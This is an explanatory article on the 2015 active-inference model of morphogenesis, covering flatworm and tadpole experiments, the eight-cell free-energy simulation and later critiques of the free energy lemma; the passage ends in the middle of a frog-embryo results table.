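# Morphogenesis as active inference: the 2015 free-energy model of Friston, Levin, Sengupta and Pezzulo

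## Body shape and active inference before 2015

Morphogenesis is the process by which cells form the shape of a body or organ. In *Knowing one's place*, Friston, Levin and colleagues (2015) proposed that it works by a kind of statistical inference. In their model, every cell carries the same model of the finished body, infers its own place in that body from chemical signals, and moves and secretes signals until those it senses match what the model predicts for that place. The idea interests people who study AI because it describes parts without a brain as doing something very like pursuing a goal, which bears on when a machine's behaviour should be described the same way.

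### Knowing when to stop

When a planarian, a flatworm about the size of a toenail clipping, is cut into pieces, the pieces grow into whole worms. In 1898 T. H. Morgan looked for the smallest piece that could regrow a worm. According to Sánchez Alvarado (2012), in *Q&A*, Morgan measured a worm under the microscope, made an enlarged cardboard replica, and cut matching pieces from the cardboard as he cut the animal. The replica weighed 279.5 mg, and the smallest fragment that regrew a complete worm matched 1 mg of cardboard, or about 1/279 of the animal. The new tissue comes from neoblasts, stem cells that make up roughly a quarter of the worm's cells. Radiation that kills neoblasts also ends regeneration.

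Stem cells explain where new tissue comes from, but not what it should become or why growth stops when it does. Biologists use the term target morphology for the shape that a group of cells tends to reach, and at which growth and remodelling stop. Durant, Lobo and colleagues (2016), in *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, point out that when a blade cuts a worm in half, it separates cells that were neighbours with the same position in the body. One group then builds a tail and the other a head, so each must be getting information from the rest of its fragment.

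Genetics does predict some of this. If experimenters suppress the gene for β-catenin, a signalling protein, worms grow two heads, or heads all the way round. If they raise β-catenin activity, worms grow two tails. Durant and colleagues used a thought experiment to describe a case that no one could yet predict. An experimenter kills half the neoblasts in a planarian with a rounded head, replaces them with neoblasts from a species with a pointed head, and then cuts off the head. The new head might be round, pointed or something in between, or it might never stop growing, because neither population of cells can reach its usual shape. Durant and colleagues wrote in 2016 that no model could make any prediction, even a wrong one. Friston and colleagues had made the same complaint a year earlier, writing that a biologist who wants a particular change of shape has little guidance on which of the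 many genes and proteins to alter.

Some planarian species reproduce by splitting and regrowing, so any mutation that does not kill the stem cell carrying it can spread through the lineage. Levin, in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), notes that cells within one such worm can have different numbers of chromosome sets, yet the animals rebuild their anatomy almost perfectly. This suggests that the worms do not need an accurate genome in every cell to regrow the right shape, though perhaps the mutations that survive are just the ones that do not affect patterning.

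### Tadpole faces

One test of whether a body has a target shape is whether it regrows a lost part. Another is whether it corrects misplaced parts. Vandenberg and colleagues ran the second test in 2012 by disrupting a proton pump in embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. The tadpoles developed a wide range of facial defects, some of which shrank before metamorphosis began. In *Bioelectric networks* (2023), Levin describes the displaced organs as moving along new paths, as far as needed, to form a normal frog face.

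Later measurements support a weaker claim. Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, deformed tadpole faces in four ways and tracked them between two early stages of development. After thioridazine, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, more than 60% of tadpoles had severely malformed facial cartilage at the earlier stage and 13% at the later one. Their nostrils were more than 10° out of line at first but ended within 3° of normal. Among tadpoles exposed to ethanol, the share with severe defects fell from 24% to 12%. But some tadpoles repaired one eye and not the other. Tadpoles given the drug ICI 118,551 barely recovered, and 90 to 98% had severely malformed or missing cartilage at every stage. The team concluded that tadpoles of this age can reshape cartilage but cannot replace missing pieces.

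*Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* (Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin, 2025) compared thioridazine with ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. Thioridazine tadpoles again recovered a normal eye shape and mouth angle, though two cartilages of the lower jaw stayed slightly abnormal. Ivermectin tadpoles had misshapen rather than missing parts, so on the earlier view they should have improved. Instead, their jaws narrowed further, and eyes that had been normal became abnormal. Facial nerve patterns also differed considerably between the two groups, which may be a clue to what repair requires.

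Tadpole faces tend towards a normal form after some disturbances but drift away from it after others. A theory in which cells hold a model of the right shape has to explain both outcomes.

### Two heads, one genome

The most striking case suggests that experimenters can change the target body plan. Planarian cells connect to their neighbours through gap junctions, protein channels that pass ions and small molecules directly between them. In *Long-range neural and gap junction protein-mediated cues control polarity during planarian regeneration*, Oviedo, Morokuma and colleagues (2010) interfered with these channels and with signals from the nervous system. Heads with brains grew from wounds that would normally have grown something else. When the researchers cut the worms again, with no further treatment, the altered body plan came back.

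Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, followed the effect over many rounds of cutting. They removed the heads and tails of *Dugesia japonica* worms and kept the trunks for about three days in octanol, which blocks gap junctions and washes out of the tissue within 24 hours. A quarter of the trunks grew two heads, 72% looked normal, and a few grew into eyeless shapes. The team then cut the two-headed worms again in plain water, and all 100 regrew two heads.

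At first the researchers assumed that the drug had not affected the normal-looking worms. But when they cut 155 of these in plain water, 23% grew two heads, close to the original proportion. Untreated fragments of that size never do this. Even neighbouring pieces from a single worm could differ in how many heads they grew. Before the second cut, the altered worms had matched ordinary ones in anatomy, stem cell distribution and the activity of several head and tail genes, but they differed electrically. A voltage-sensitive dye showed that the tail region of worms that later grew two heads had a charge pattern resembling a head's.

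To test whether voltage helped cause the change or only accompanied it, the team treated 102 two-headed worms with a drug that shifts cell voltage the other way. Of these, 34% returned to a single head and kept it through at least four more rounds of cutting, while every untreated worm stayed two-headed. This is good evidence that voltage helps to set the target. It does not show that the worm stores the target as voltage, because two thirds of the treated animals did not reset, the dye reaches only the outermost layers of cells, and untested genes might also differ.

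In Tufts University's *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms’ regenerative body plan after injury* (2017), Levin put the result more strongly, saying that bioelectric properties can permanently override the body shape "called for by a genome". But the genome still encodes the channels and pumps that produce the voltages, and suppressing three gap-junction genes also produces two heads. A safer reading is that one genome supports at least two stable target body shapes, and a temporary disturbance can move a worm from one to the other. Some changes in shape do not last. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015), Emmons-Bell and colleagues used octanol on another planarian species. The worms grew heads shaped like those of related species, but the heads returned to their original shape within about 30 days.

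### Surprise and free energy

A cell in any of these animals can detect only what reaches its own surface, and it must use that information to behave as the right part of the body. Friston and colleagues treated this as a problem of inference and applied methods from theories of the brain.

Friston and colleagues started from a generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes produce the signals that a system senses. For a cell, the hidden cause is its place in the body, *x*, and the signal, *s*, is the mix of chemicals at its receptors. The model consists of a prior, *p*(*x*), which gives the probability of each place before any signal arrives, and a likelihood, *p*(*s*|*x*), which gives the probability of each signal in each place. They supposed that genes fix the numbers in the model and that chemistry inside the cell carries out the inference.

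Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability of a sensed signal under a model, −ln *p*(*s*). If head chemicals are very likely under a cell's model but its receptors pick up tail chemicals, surprise is high. Calculating surprise means adding up the probability of the signal under every possible cause, which is easy when the cell could be in only two places but usually impractical when there are many causes that depend on one another.

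Variational free energy, *F*, is a way round the difficulty. It brings in a belief, *q*(*x*), which in this theory means only a probability distribution that the internal state of the cell encodes:

*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + KL[*q*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x*|*s*)]

Free energy is surprise plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the belief and the true posterior. The posterior, *p*(*x*|*s*), is the probability Bayes' rule assigns to each place given the signal. The KL divergence is the average, over all places, of the logarithm of the ratio of the belief's probability to the posterior's, weighted by the belief's probabilities. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive when they differ, so free energy is never smaller than surprise.

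This expression for *F* contains the quantities that are too hard to calculate, but they cancel. *F* then equals the average, under the belief, of ln *q*(*x*) − ln *p*(*s*, *x*), where *p*(*s*, *x*) is the prior times the likelihood. A process can therefore reduce *F* using only the model and its current belief.

Suppose a cell is in place A or place B, with a prior of 0.5 for each. It senses a signal that has probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. The overall probability of the signal is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so its surprise is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A belief that still assigns 0.5 to each place has a KL divergence from that posterior of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223.

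| Belief in A, B | Surprise | KL divergence | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 (undecided) | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 |
| 0.8, 0.2 (correct posterior) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1, 0 (certain of A) | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 |
| 0, 1 (certain of B) | 0.693 | 1.609 | 2.303 |

With these numbers, *F* is exactly the same whether the cell becomes certain of A or ignores the signal. Surprise is the same in every row, so *F* cannot go below 0.693, however well the cell revises its belief.

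### Acting on the signal

To lower surprise itself, the cell has to sense something else, either by moving or by changing its surroundings. In the example so far this would not help, because the signal and its absence each have a probability of 0.5. If the prior is instead 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the signal has a probability of 0.74 and its absence 0.26. A cell that fails to sense the signal then has a surprise of 1.347, which is also the lowest *F* it can reach by changing its belief. If the cell moves to where it does sense the signal, surprise drops to 0.301.

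Active inference means reducing variational free energy both by changing beliefs and by acting to change what the system senses. In the example, the cell's goal is represented as a strong expectation of being in A, and action makes the expectation come true. The cell has no separate target or reward for reaching A, as an engineer might have given it. Friston and colleagues even say that the hidden causes in the model need not exist, provided that action can produce their sensory consequences. This is essential for morphogenesis, because the body that the cells' model describes does not yet exist at the start.

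The theory also needs a boundary between the cell and everything else. A Markov blanket is the set of sensory and active states that statistically separate a system's internal states from external ones. Once the blanket's state is known, the internal and external states carry no further information about each other. Friston and colleagues assign the sensory states to the surface of the cell membrane and the active states to structures such as the actin filaments beneath it, which drive movement. External states affect internal states through the sensory states, and internal states affect external states through the active states. Each cell's external states include all the other cells, so what one cell secretes becomes part of what its neighbours have to infer.

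In the 2015 paper, Friston and colleagues call the surprise term "thermodynamic free energy". This can be confusing, because their conclusion says that variational free energy is distinct from the thermodynamic free energy of physics. They add that how the two are connected far from equilibrium is still an open problem. The arithmetic above involves only probabilities, not heat or work.

Friston had developed active inference as an account of perception and movement in animals with brains. In "Life as we know it" (2013), he argued that any randomly fluctuating system with a Markov blanket, with or without a brain, would behave as if its interior were inferring the causes of its sensations. Such systems would include a single cell. The 2015 model takes its central lemma from that argument. Critics later disputed the argument's proof.

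## The 2015 model of eight cells building a body

In an early embryo, no cell is in its final place yet. Each cell has to find its place mostly from other cells' signals, which are right only once those cells have found their own places. Friston and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. If a cell's neighbours were all in place, they would be secreting the right chemicals, and the cell could easily find its own place by comparing what it sensed with its model of the body.

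The cells solve this problem with a shared model of the finished body. For each place, the model lists the signals a cell there should secrete and sense, so even a cell with only a vague guess about its place has something to secrete. As one cell's guess improves, its signals become more useful to the others.

### What a cell senses and predicts

The simulation has eight cells on a flat surface and a target body with a head, a body section and a tail. Each cell can secrete four chemical signals. Every cell secretes the first, which mainly controls spacing. Each of the other three can be on or off, which allows eight cell types, though the target uses only four of these. Friston and colleagues say they chose four signals largely for aesthetic reasons, to echo the codons of DNA.

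Pio-Lopez, Kuchling and colleagues (2022), in *Active inference, morphogenesis, and computational psychiatry*, restate the equations. In their version a cell takes ten readings:

- Four readings measure the signals that the cell itself is secreting.
- Two readings come from chemical gradients that the modellers lay across the surface, one in each direction. Each gradient rises in a straight line, so these readings amount to the cell's coordinates.
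- Four readings measure the concentration of each signal around the cell.

For cell *i*, the surrounding concentrations are

*λ*ᵢ = *τ* · Σⱼ *c*ⱼ · exp(−*k* · *d*ᵢⱼ)

Here *c*ⱼ is the list of signals that cell *j* secretes, *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between cells *i* and *j*, and *k* sets how fast signals fade with distance. At a distance of 1/*k* a signal has 37% of its original strength, and at 2/*k* it has 14%. The factor *τ* is developmental time. Neighbours barely affect a cell's readings at first, but cells become steadily more sensitive as *τ* increases, as if receptors were gradually appearing on their surfaces.

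The shared model stores ten expected readings for each of the eight places, or 80 numbers. The 32 surrounding concentrations can be calculated from the other 48 numbers with the formula above. To specify a body, the modeller therefore needs only eight positions and eight secretion profiles.

A cell's internal state consists of eight numbers, *u*₁ to *u*₈, one for each place. The softmax function turns them into a belief:

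*q*ₙ = exp(*u*ₙ) / Σₘ exp(*u*ₘ)

The results are all positive and add up to 1, so *q*ₙ can serve as the probability that the cell belongs in place *n*. The cell's prediction, *g*, is the average of the eight stored lists of readings, weighted by these probabilities. The prediction error, *ε*, is the actual readings minus *g*.

With Gaussian noise, and without constants and higher-order terms, free energy reduces to a sum of squares:

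*F* = ½ *Π*ₛ |*ε*|² + ½ *Π*ᵤ |*u*|²

The two weights are precisions, or inverse variances. *Π*ₛ applies to the signals, and *Π*ᵤ to a prior that the internal numbers lie around zero. Friston and colleagues set their logarithms to 2 and −2, so the precisions are about 7.4 and 0.135. A prior this weak lets the internal numbers spread widely, which softmax turns into near certainty about one place. In effect, each cell expects to be some definite part of the body, but not any particular part.

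The belief changes by moving down the slope of *F*. Raising *u*ₙ slightly shifts the prediction towards *g*ₙ, the stored readings for place *n*, at a rate of *q*ₙ(*g*ₙ − *g*). The update is therefore

d*u*ₙ/d*t* = *Π*ₛ *q*ₙ (*g*ₙ − *g*) · *ε* − *Π*ᵤ *u*ₙ

A place gains support when its stored readings and the actual readings differ from the current prediction in the same direction. The last term weakly moves the cell back towards being undecided between places. In this equation, Pio-Lopez and colleagues print a slope with respect to the cell's actions, which looks like a misprint because beliefs depend on the internal numbers. Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues (2020), in *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*, take the slope with respect to internal states in a related model of 256 simulated neurons.

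A cell's actions also follow the downward slope of the same *F*. The cell secretes more of a signal when it predicts more than it is secreting, and it moves in the direction that brings what it senses closer to what it predicts. To choose that direction, it must detect how concentrations differ from one side of itself to the other, so the model needs cells that have receptors spread over their surfaces and are not too small compared with the gradients. Friston and colleagues justify the descent on *F* with the free energy lemma from Friston's 2013 article, but they program it directly into the simulation.

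### One belief step

A small calculation, not taken from either paper, illustrates the belief update. Suppose there are only two places and one signal. The model predicts a reading of 1 in place A and 0 in place B. A cell with internal numbers (0, 0) gives each place a probability of 0.5, so it predicts a reading of 0.5. It senses 0.8, so the error is 0.3.

With a signal precision of 1, the slope for A is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.075, and the slope for B is −0.075. The prior has no effect yet because both internal numbers are zero. A step of four times the slope moves the internal numbers to (0.3, −0.3). The probability of A rises to 0.646, and the error falls to 0.154. With a prior precision of 0.135, the total cost drops from 0.045 to 0.024, and about half of the new total comes from the prior.

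With these weights, the cell would settle at a probability of about 0.64 for A, so the step has slightly overshot. With the 2015 model's stronger signal weight of 7.4, it would settle at about 0.75. It could become more certain only if its reading changed, which can happen through movement and secretion.

This toy example does not show how each cell gets its own place, because a second cell with the same reading would take the same step towards the same place. In the full model, two cells in one place produce too much signal there and leave a gap elsewhere. Both then sense concentrations that differ from those they predict, and the remaining error can push them apart.

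### From a cluster to a body

All eight cells started at the same point, with small random differences in their internal numbers. They obey the same equations, so without some random difference they would have stayed identical.

The main run lasted 32 time steps, each representing several minutes. The cells spread out quickly towards the target positions and took on distinct types at about the eighth step. The total free energy of all the cells rose at first and then fell a long way. Friston and colleagues attribute the rise to cells dispersing too fast on the first step, which they say is common with nonlinear models. Ramstead and colleagues, describing the same run, attribute the rise to the cells inferring their own types.

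The final shape was recognisable but imperfect. The team stopped the run early to show cells whose identities were still partly uncertain. The uncertainty was between head and body and between body and tail, but not between head and tail, which makes sense if neighbouring parts of the body have similar signals. Friston and colleagues write that the uncertainty cleared up when the run continued, but they do not show those results.

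To test regeneration, Friston and colleagues ran the model for eight steps and cut the cluster in two. They then copied the cells in each half, keeping every copy's position and partly formed belief, and let the halves develop separately for another 32 steps. The cells partly lost their types and then rebuilt the whole form. Cells that had been bound for the tail made a new head as well. The half from the head end developed more slowly, and the paper does not show it reaching its final form.

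This resembles splitting an early embryo more than cutting up an adult flatworm, because the cells had only just begun to differentiate. The modellers also supplied the replacement cells, which a real fragment has to grow. Still, the run shows that a cell's early differentiation is reversible in this model, and that a fragment can rebuild the whole without being told what is missing. Every cell has the full plan, and the mismatch between that plan and what the cell senses is enough to restart the process.

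The team also altered what the cells could sense, while leaving their model of the body unchanged:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the outside gradients | Cells fail to migrate or differentiate properly and stay confused about their identity |
| Increase sensitivity to the vertical gradient | The body is squashed vertically |
| Double sensitivity to a cell's own signals | Cells fail to migrate or differentiate, and the whole form shrinks |
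| Reduce sensitivity to the second signal, which head cells secrete | The head is smaller |
| Reduce sensitivity to the third signal | Body cells fail to differentiate |

The body is squashed because the cells' receptors exaggerate the vertical gradient by half, so each cell gets the reading it expects after travelling only two thirds of the distance, and stops there. The paper's text describes doubled sensitivity to the cell's own signals, but the figure caption describes a decrease.

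Friston and colleagues present these results as examples of possible predictions about drugs that interfere with signalling between cells. They did not compare the results with data from any animal. Some of the predictions are not very distinctive, since many models in which cells follow chemical signals would produce a smaller head when cells respond less to the head signal. The more interesting possibility is that a body can develop wrongly even though every cell has a correct model of it. This might help explain why tadpole faces improved after some drugs and got worse after others. On this account, cells should correct a displaced organ if their sensing still works, but a lasting fault in their sensing could keep them in the wrong shape. The 2015 simulations did not test that idea.

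### Is there only one lowest point?

Friston and colleagues make a stronger claim than the simulations require. They write that free energy is at its minimum if and only if every cell has a unique place and has inferred it correctly, and that this guarantees success. Their reason is that a cell can only be in one place at a time, but that would still allow two cells to fill the same place.

A better informal argument makes it plausible that the target body has the lowest total free energy. If every place has one cell secreting the right signals, all the readings can match the model and the errors almost vanish, though not completely, because the prior leaves each cell's inference slightly uncertain. If two cells share a place, another place is empty and some concentrations will generally be wrong.

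Even with the outside gradients, the free-energy minimum is not unique. The cells are interchangeable, so there are 8! = 40,320 equally good ways to assign them to the eight places. Without the gradients there are many more solutions. The signals between cells depend only on distance, so sliding, rotating or reflecting the whole body leaves every concentration unchanged.

A bigger gap is that the cells may not reach a lowest point even if one exists. Cells that only move downhill can get stuck in a shallow dip, such as an arrangement where two of them compete for one place and every small move raises the free energy of both. Each cell also lowers its own free energy rather than the total, and it can increase its neighbours' errors by moving or secreting. A proof would have to rule out such traps or show that cells escape them.

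The paper contains no such proof. It illustrates the claim with individual runs and gives no success rate over many random starts. Friston and colleagues report that the outside gradients made the result more robust with more than four cells, which would be odd if success were guaranteed without them. *Multiscale integration* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2019) repeats, without adding a proof, that the target shape minimises the free energy of the whole group. The 2020 paper on simulated neurons also adds no proof when it repeats that each cell's minimum coincides with the group's.

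### What the modellers supplied

The modellers chose the body's eight positions and secretion profiles and gave every cell the same copy of this plan. The simulation explains how cells with a shared plan could divide up the parts among themselves, but not where the plan came from.

The two-headed flatworms are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Friston and colleagues' assumption that genes encode the plan. If genes alone fixed the plan, a few days in octanol should not change the body that a worm regrows months later. The paper mentions such worms and suggests that cells might learn parts of their model during growth, as some robots learn the layout of their own bodies. But the simulated cells only revise their beliefs about which place is theirs, not the plan itself.

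The model also relies heavily on the outside gradients, which give each cell its coordinates and fix which way the body faces. This makes the original chicken-and-egg problem easier, because a cell can infer its position without its neighbours and needs their signals mainly to settle which cell goes where. Friston and colleagues say the gradients are not strictly necessary, and suggest that a model with several levels might handle larger bodies better.

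The model has no cell division either. The number of cells matches the number of places from the start, and after the cut the modellers restore that number by copying cells. The simulated cells stop moving when their readings fit, but this cannot explain how a regrowing worm stops adding tissue at the right size. The target is also static, so the model has nothing like a beating heart, although the modellers propose adding movement later.

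Friston and colleagues call the work a proof of principle and say that the framework does not depend on these particular choices about genes, positions and signals. To connect the model with real tissue, they propose dynamic causal modelling, a statistical method neuroscientists developed to estimate how brain regions influence one another from recordings of their activity. For an embryo, the recordings would be signal concentrations measured over time, and reaction rates would replace connections between neurons. Researchers could then estimate the parameters of the cells' model from data instead of choosing them, and compare rival models by how well each accounts for the measurements.

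## Later simulations, a frog experiment and the disputed proof, 2020 to 2024

Kuchling, Friston, Georgiev and Levin studied two-headed flatworms in *Morphogenesis as Bayesian inference* (2020), using the same kind of simulated cells as the 2015 model. According to Pio-Lopez and colleagues, the team produced worms with two heads or two tails by changing parameters outside the cells, while every cell kept its original model of the body.

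Kuchling's team also modelled the first steps of cancer by making a single cell infer wrongly what it should sense and how it should act among its neighbours. Simple changes to the inference could produce a malformed body or rescue one, again without altering the shared model. If real tissue works this way, doctors might correct some defects by changing the signals that cells receive, without changing their genes.

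This could explain how a second head appears, but it is harder to see why the head keeps growing back after the octanol has washed out. Cells that still predict a one-headed body should build that body once their signals return to normal. Something other than the plan, such as a lasting change in the signals, would have to carry the memory of the second head.

The journal published several comments on the paper. In one, *The art of abstraction* (2020), Annila, a physicist at the University of Helsinki, admired the modelling but doubted that it explains development. Annila argued that such a model correlates inputs with outputs, whereas in reality causes lead to effects. A real developing system "does not know where it is on its way", Annila wrote. A cell follows a chemical gradient until the gradient disappears, without needing a target. On this view, the simulation could predict a shape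 correctly even if cells contain nothing like a belief about it.

Another comment, *"Constraining" the probability toward a specified attractor* (2020), gave more support to the idea that the whole body constrains its parts. It cited a 1945 finding by the embryologist G. Fankhauser about newts with extra sets of chromosomes. Their cells are twice the normal size, but their organs and ducts are normal-sized because they contain half as many cells. The finding supports a target at the level of the organ, but it is a problem for the eight-cell model, which has one place for each cell, so four double-sized cells would leave half the places empty.

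Kuchling, Friston and colleagues published *Integrating variational approaches to pattern formation into a deeper physics* (2020) in reply to the comments. The "deeper physics" was already part of the original paper, which tried to derive the cells' inference from the laws of motion.

### Cells and the principle of least action

Physicists can derive nearly all laws of motion from Hamilton's principle. For a ball in flight, they subtract the potential energy from the kinetic energy at each instant and add up the results over the whole flight. The total is called the action. Slightly changing the path the ball takes would leave the action almost the same, and that path is usually the one with the least action.

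In *Forced Friends*, Radomski and Dołęga (2024) reconstruct how Kuchling's team applied the physics to cells. The team added a term for friction, because cells lose energy, and considered the average motion of many particles instead of each particle's path. They then rewrote the action as surprise accumulated along a path and replaced surprise with variational free energy, which is never less than surprise. These steps make development appear to be a process of inference that follows from a principle of physics.

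Radomski and Dołęga object to most of these steps. The friction term, which Lord Rayleigh devised for vibrations, assumes that friction is proportional to speed. Rayleigh knew that it did not extend easily to energy lost as heat, and losses in living tissue can depend on the tissue's history. Averaging is a problem because, if a group of cells does not behave as the principle requires, the modeller can keep adding cells until the larger group does, and no theory determines which groupings are legitimate. A system might also take billions of years to approach the path of least action, which would make the claim impossible to check.

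The free energy principle is the claim that any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimising variational free energy. Radomski and Dołęga also argue that this principle cannot both apply to organisms and be equivalent to Hamilton's principle, because Hamilton's principle covers only systems that conserve energy, and organisms do not. They would accept an analogy between the two principles instead.

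The dilemma is strongest against sweeping statements elsewhere in the literature that living systems obey Hamilton's principle. Kuchling's team used a modified version of the principle, so the objections about friction and averaging matter more for their paper than the dilemma does. These criticisms don't make the simulated worms wrong, but they weaken one of the two reasons for thinking that real cells have to work as the simulated ones do. The other reason is the free energy lemma.

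### What the lemma says

In "Life as we know it" (2013), Friston divided the state of a randomly fluctuating system into external (*e*), sensory (*s*), active (*a*) and internal (*i*) parts. The system is ergodic, which means that over a very long run it spends a fixed share of its time in each state. Those shares give the probabilities *p*. According to the lemma, there is then a belief *q* about the external states, set by the internal state, for which the internal and active states move down the slope of

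*F*(*s*, *a*, *i*) = −ln *p*(*s*, *a*, *i*) + KL[*q*(*e*|*i*) ‖ *p*(*e*|*s*, *a*, *i*)]

The motion may also circle around the slope as it descends, like water going down a drain. If the lemma is right, having a Markov blanket is enough for a cell to perform inference.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, went through the 2013 argument step by step and found that it fails. They do not cite the 2015 cell paper, but their result applies to it because Friston and colleagues relied there on the 2013 article for the proof of the lemma. The equations in the 2015 paper also include velocities and accelerations, not only positions, but Biehl and colleagues showed that their counterexamples also work for equations of that form.

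The dispute arises partly because "Markov blanket" has had two definitions. Under the first, external states do not directly affect internal or active states, and internal states do not directly affect external or sensory states. Under the second, internal and external states are statistically independent given the blanket. Later papers treated the first as implying the second. Biehl and colleagues constructed a four-variable system that meets the first definition but not the second. A correlation of about 0.15, calculated from their figures, remains between its internal and external states after allowing for the blanket. This can happen because past blanket states may have affected both sides, and the blanket's present state does not record its past. They also built a system whose internal and external states do affect each other directly, but with strengths tuned so that the remaining correlation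 cancels. So a membrane that blocks direct contact does not by itself give a cell the statistical separation that the argument depends on.

### Two small counterexamples

The lemma fails even when both definitions hold. In one of the counterexamples, the sensory, active and internal states each drift back to zero while noise disturbs them, and none affects the others. The only link in the whole system is from the active state to the external one:

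d*e*/d*t* = −*e* + *a*/2 + noise

If we know the active state *a*, our best estimate of the external state is *a*/4. For the lemma to hold, the KL divergence between belief and posterior must stay the same as *a* changes. But the belief depends only on the internal state, which has no connection with *a*. Changing *a* therefore changes the posterior without changing the belief, so the divergence changes whichever belief we choose.

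The lemma was supposed to cover every ergodic system with a blanket, including one whose interior senses nothing and controls nothing, even though such a system does not resemble a cell much. Biehl and colleagues note that one way to save the lemma is to let the belief depend on the sensory and active states as well. The lemma then becomes trivially true, because we can define the belief to be the posterior.

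Another counterexample concerns the step from the lemma to inference. Zero slope doesn't guarantee that the KL divergence is at its minimum, because a plateau at any height also has zero slope. Friston had argued in 2013 that it does, and that the belief must therefore equal the posterior. The 2015 paper also concludes that the divergence falls to zero.

Biehl and colleagues used a chain in which the external, sensory, active and internal states each influence only their neighbours. Given the sensory state *s*, the posterior for the external state is a bell curve centred at *s*/2 with a variance of 1. Suppose the "belief" is a bell curve of the same width whose centre is fixed at 10. The KL divergence between the two is then ½(10 − *s*/2)², which does not depend on the active or internal state, so the system moves exactly as the lemma requires. But the belief never responds to what the system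 senses, and the divergence is 50 when *s* is zero.

### The reply and the narrower claim

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, accepted some of these points but denied that any of them undermines the principle. They agreed that neither definition of the blanket implies the other in general and that early versions of the theory had left out necessary conditions. In their version, both definitions must hold, and the circling part of the motion must not link internal or active states with external or sensory ones. This rules out the single-link counterexample, in which that motion links active and external states.

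They also changed what encodes the belief to the average internal state for a given state of the blanket, rather than the internal state at any particular moment, so inference appears only on average. They argued that the size of the gap between belief and posterior does not matter if it is roughly constant, since adding a constant leaves every slope unchanged, but admitted that nothing guarantees a constant gap. Their remaining claim is that a system which settles into a steady state can always be read as approximating approximate inference, and they give a mercury thermometer as an example.

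Biehl and colleagues had already discussed the move to averages and regarded it as a different theory, which their proof does not refute. But they doubted that it locates the belief inside the system, because the blanket determines the average internal state, so one could equally say that the blanket encodes the belief.

They had also examined a stricter version of the theory that removes nearly all circling between the four groups of states. If the first definition of the blanket also holds, sensory states no longer directly affect the interior and active states no longer directly affect the outside, which makes the words "sensory" and "active" hard to justify. Friston, Da Costa and Parr treat this arrangement as a special case that may be common where influences are short-range, as in a simple cell. The simulated cells of 2015 do not fit this case, because their receptors directly affect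 the interior and their secretions directly affect other cells.

In a later critique, *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2022) examined how often the newer conditions hold in weakly coupled linear systems with noise, which are about the simplest case available. The conditions held only for a narrow range of parameters and required a symmetry between perception and action that is unusual in living things. The free energy argument also treats the motion of an average state as if it were the average of the motions, but the two are not equal in general, even for these systems.

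The argument is also hard to apply to development, because it relies on a steady state and an embryo keeps changing. Annila had made a similar complaint about the 2020 simulations. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes*, set out a version of the theory for systems whose statistics stay constant over time. A defender could say that the finished body is the steady state and that the equations also describe the approach to it, but someone would have to show this for real tissue.

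Biehl and colleagues say that their objections do not affect models that assume a free-energy-minimising agent from the start. The 2015 model, the 2020 simulations and those of Pio-Lopez and colleagues all make this assumption, so their results still hold for cells that minimise free energy. However, the critique removes the mathematical guarantee that real cells do so simply because they have membranes and persist, so whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

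### Cells that trust the wrong things

Pio-Lopez and colleagues changed precision, the weight a cell gives to its signals or to its prior beliefs, whereas the earlier simulations had changed the signals reaching the cells. Some theories in psychiatry attribute symptoms of schizophrenia and autism to badly set precision in the brain, and the team wanted to see what similar faults would do to a body. They did not claim a one-to-one match between psychiatric conditions and birth defects.

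Their simulated worm has eight cells, divided among head, pharynx, intestine and tail. When every cell gave its sensory signals far too much weight, all of them became intestinal cells and stayed roughly in a circle. The team compared the result to a tumour made of one cell type. This probably happened because all the cells start near the centre, where early signals are misleading, and the affected cells relied on those signals too heavily. With only two affected cells, one head cell was left stranded near the intestine, and the intestinal mass grew with the number of affected cells.

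The team next gave every cell a strong prior belief that it was an intestinal cell. The cells behaved like intestinal cells for 28 time steps and then began to recover. They moved towards their proper places and partly took on the right types, though the head and tail remained imperfect. When sensory precision was set too low, the intestinal cells never differentiated, and one of the two pharynx cells got stuck between an undifferentiated cell and a tail cell.

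Pio-Lopez and colleagues also tried to rescue the body that had two oversensitive cells. When they reduced the signal concentrations and made those two cells less sensitive to signals from the others, all eight cells reached the right places and became the right types. They compared this treatment to antipsychotic drugs, most of which make neurons less sensitive to dopamine. They left testing the rescue in living animals to future work.

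### Thioridazine in frog embryos

The animal experiment in the same paper tested a broader prediction. Active inference theorists often suppose that dopamine helps set precision in the brain. If it does something similar in embryos, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors should lower sensory precision and disturb development, including outside the nervous system. The team kept *Xenopus* embryos in a 90 micromolar solution of the dopamine blocker thioridazine from stage 12.5 to stage 26, then examined them under a microscope at stage 45, when they were swimming tadpoles. Each of the six trials had 100 treated embryos and 100 controls.

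| Defect | Treated, of 600 | Most in one treated trial | Controls, of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal face | 81 | 55 | 0 |
| Oedema (swelling from fluid) | 76 | 46 | 9 |
| Pale pigment | 43 | 22 | 0 |
| Kinked body | 29 | 14 | 14 |
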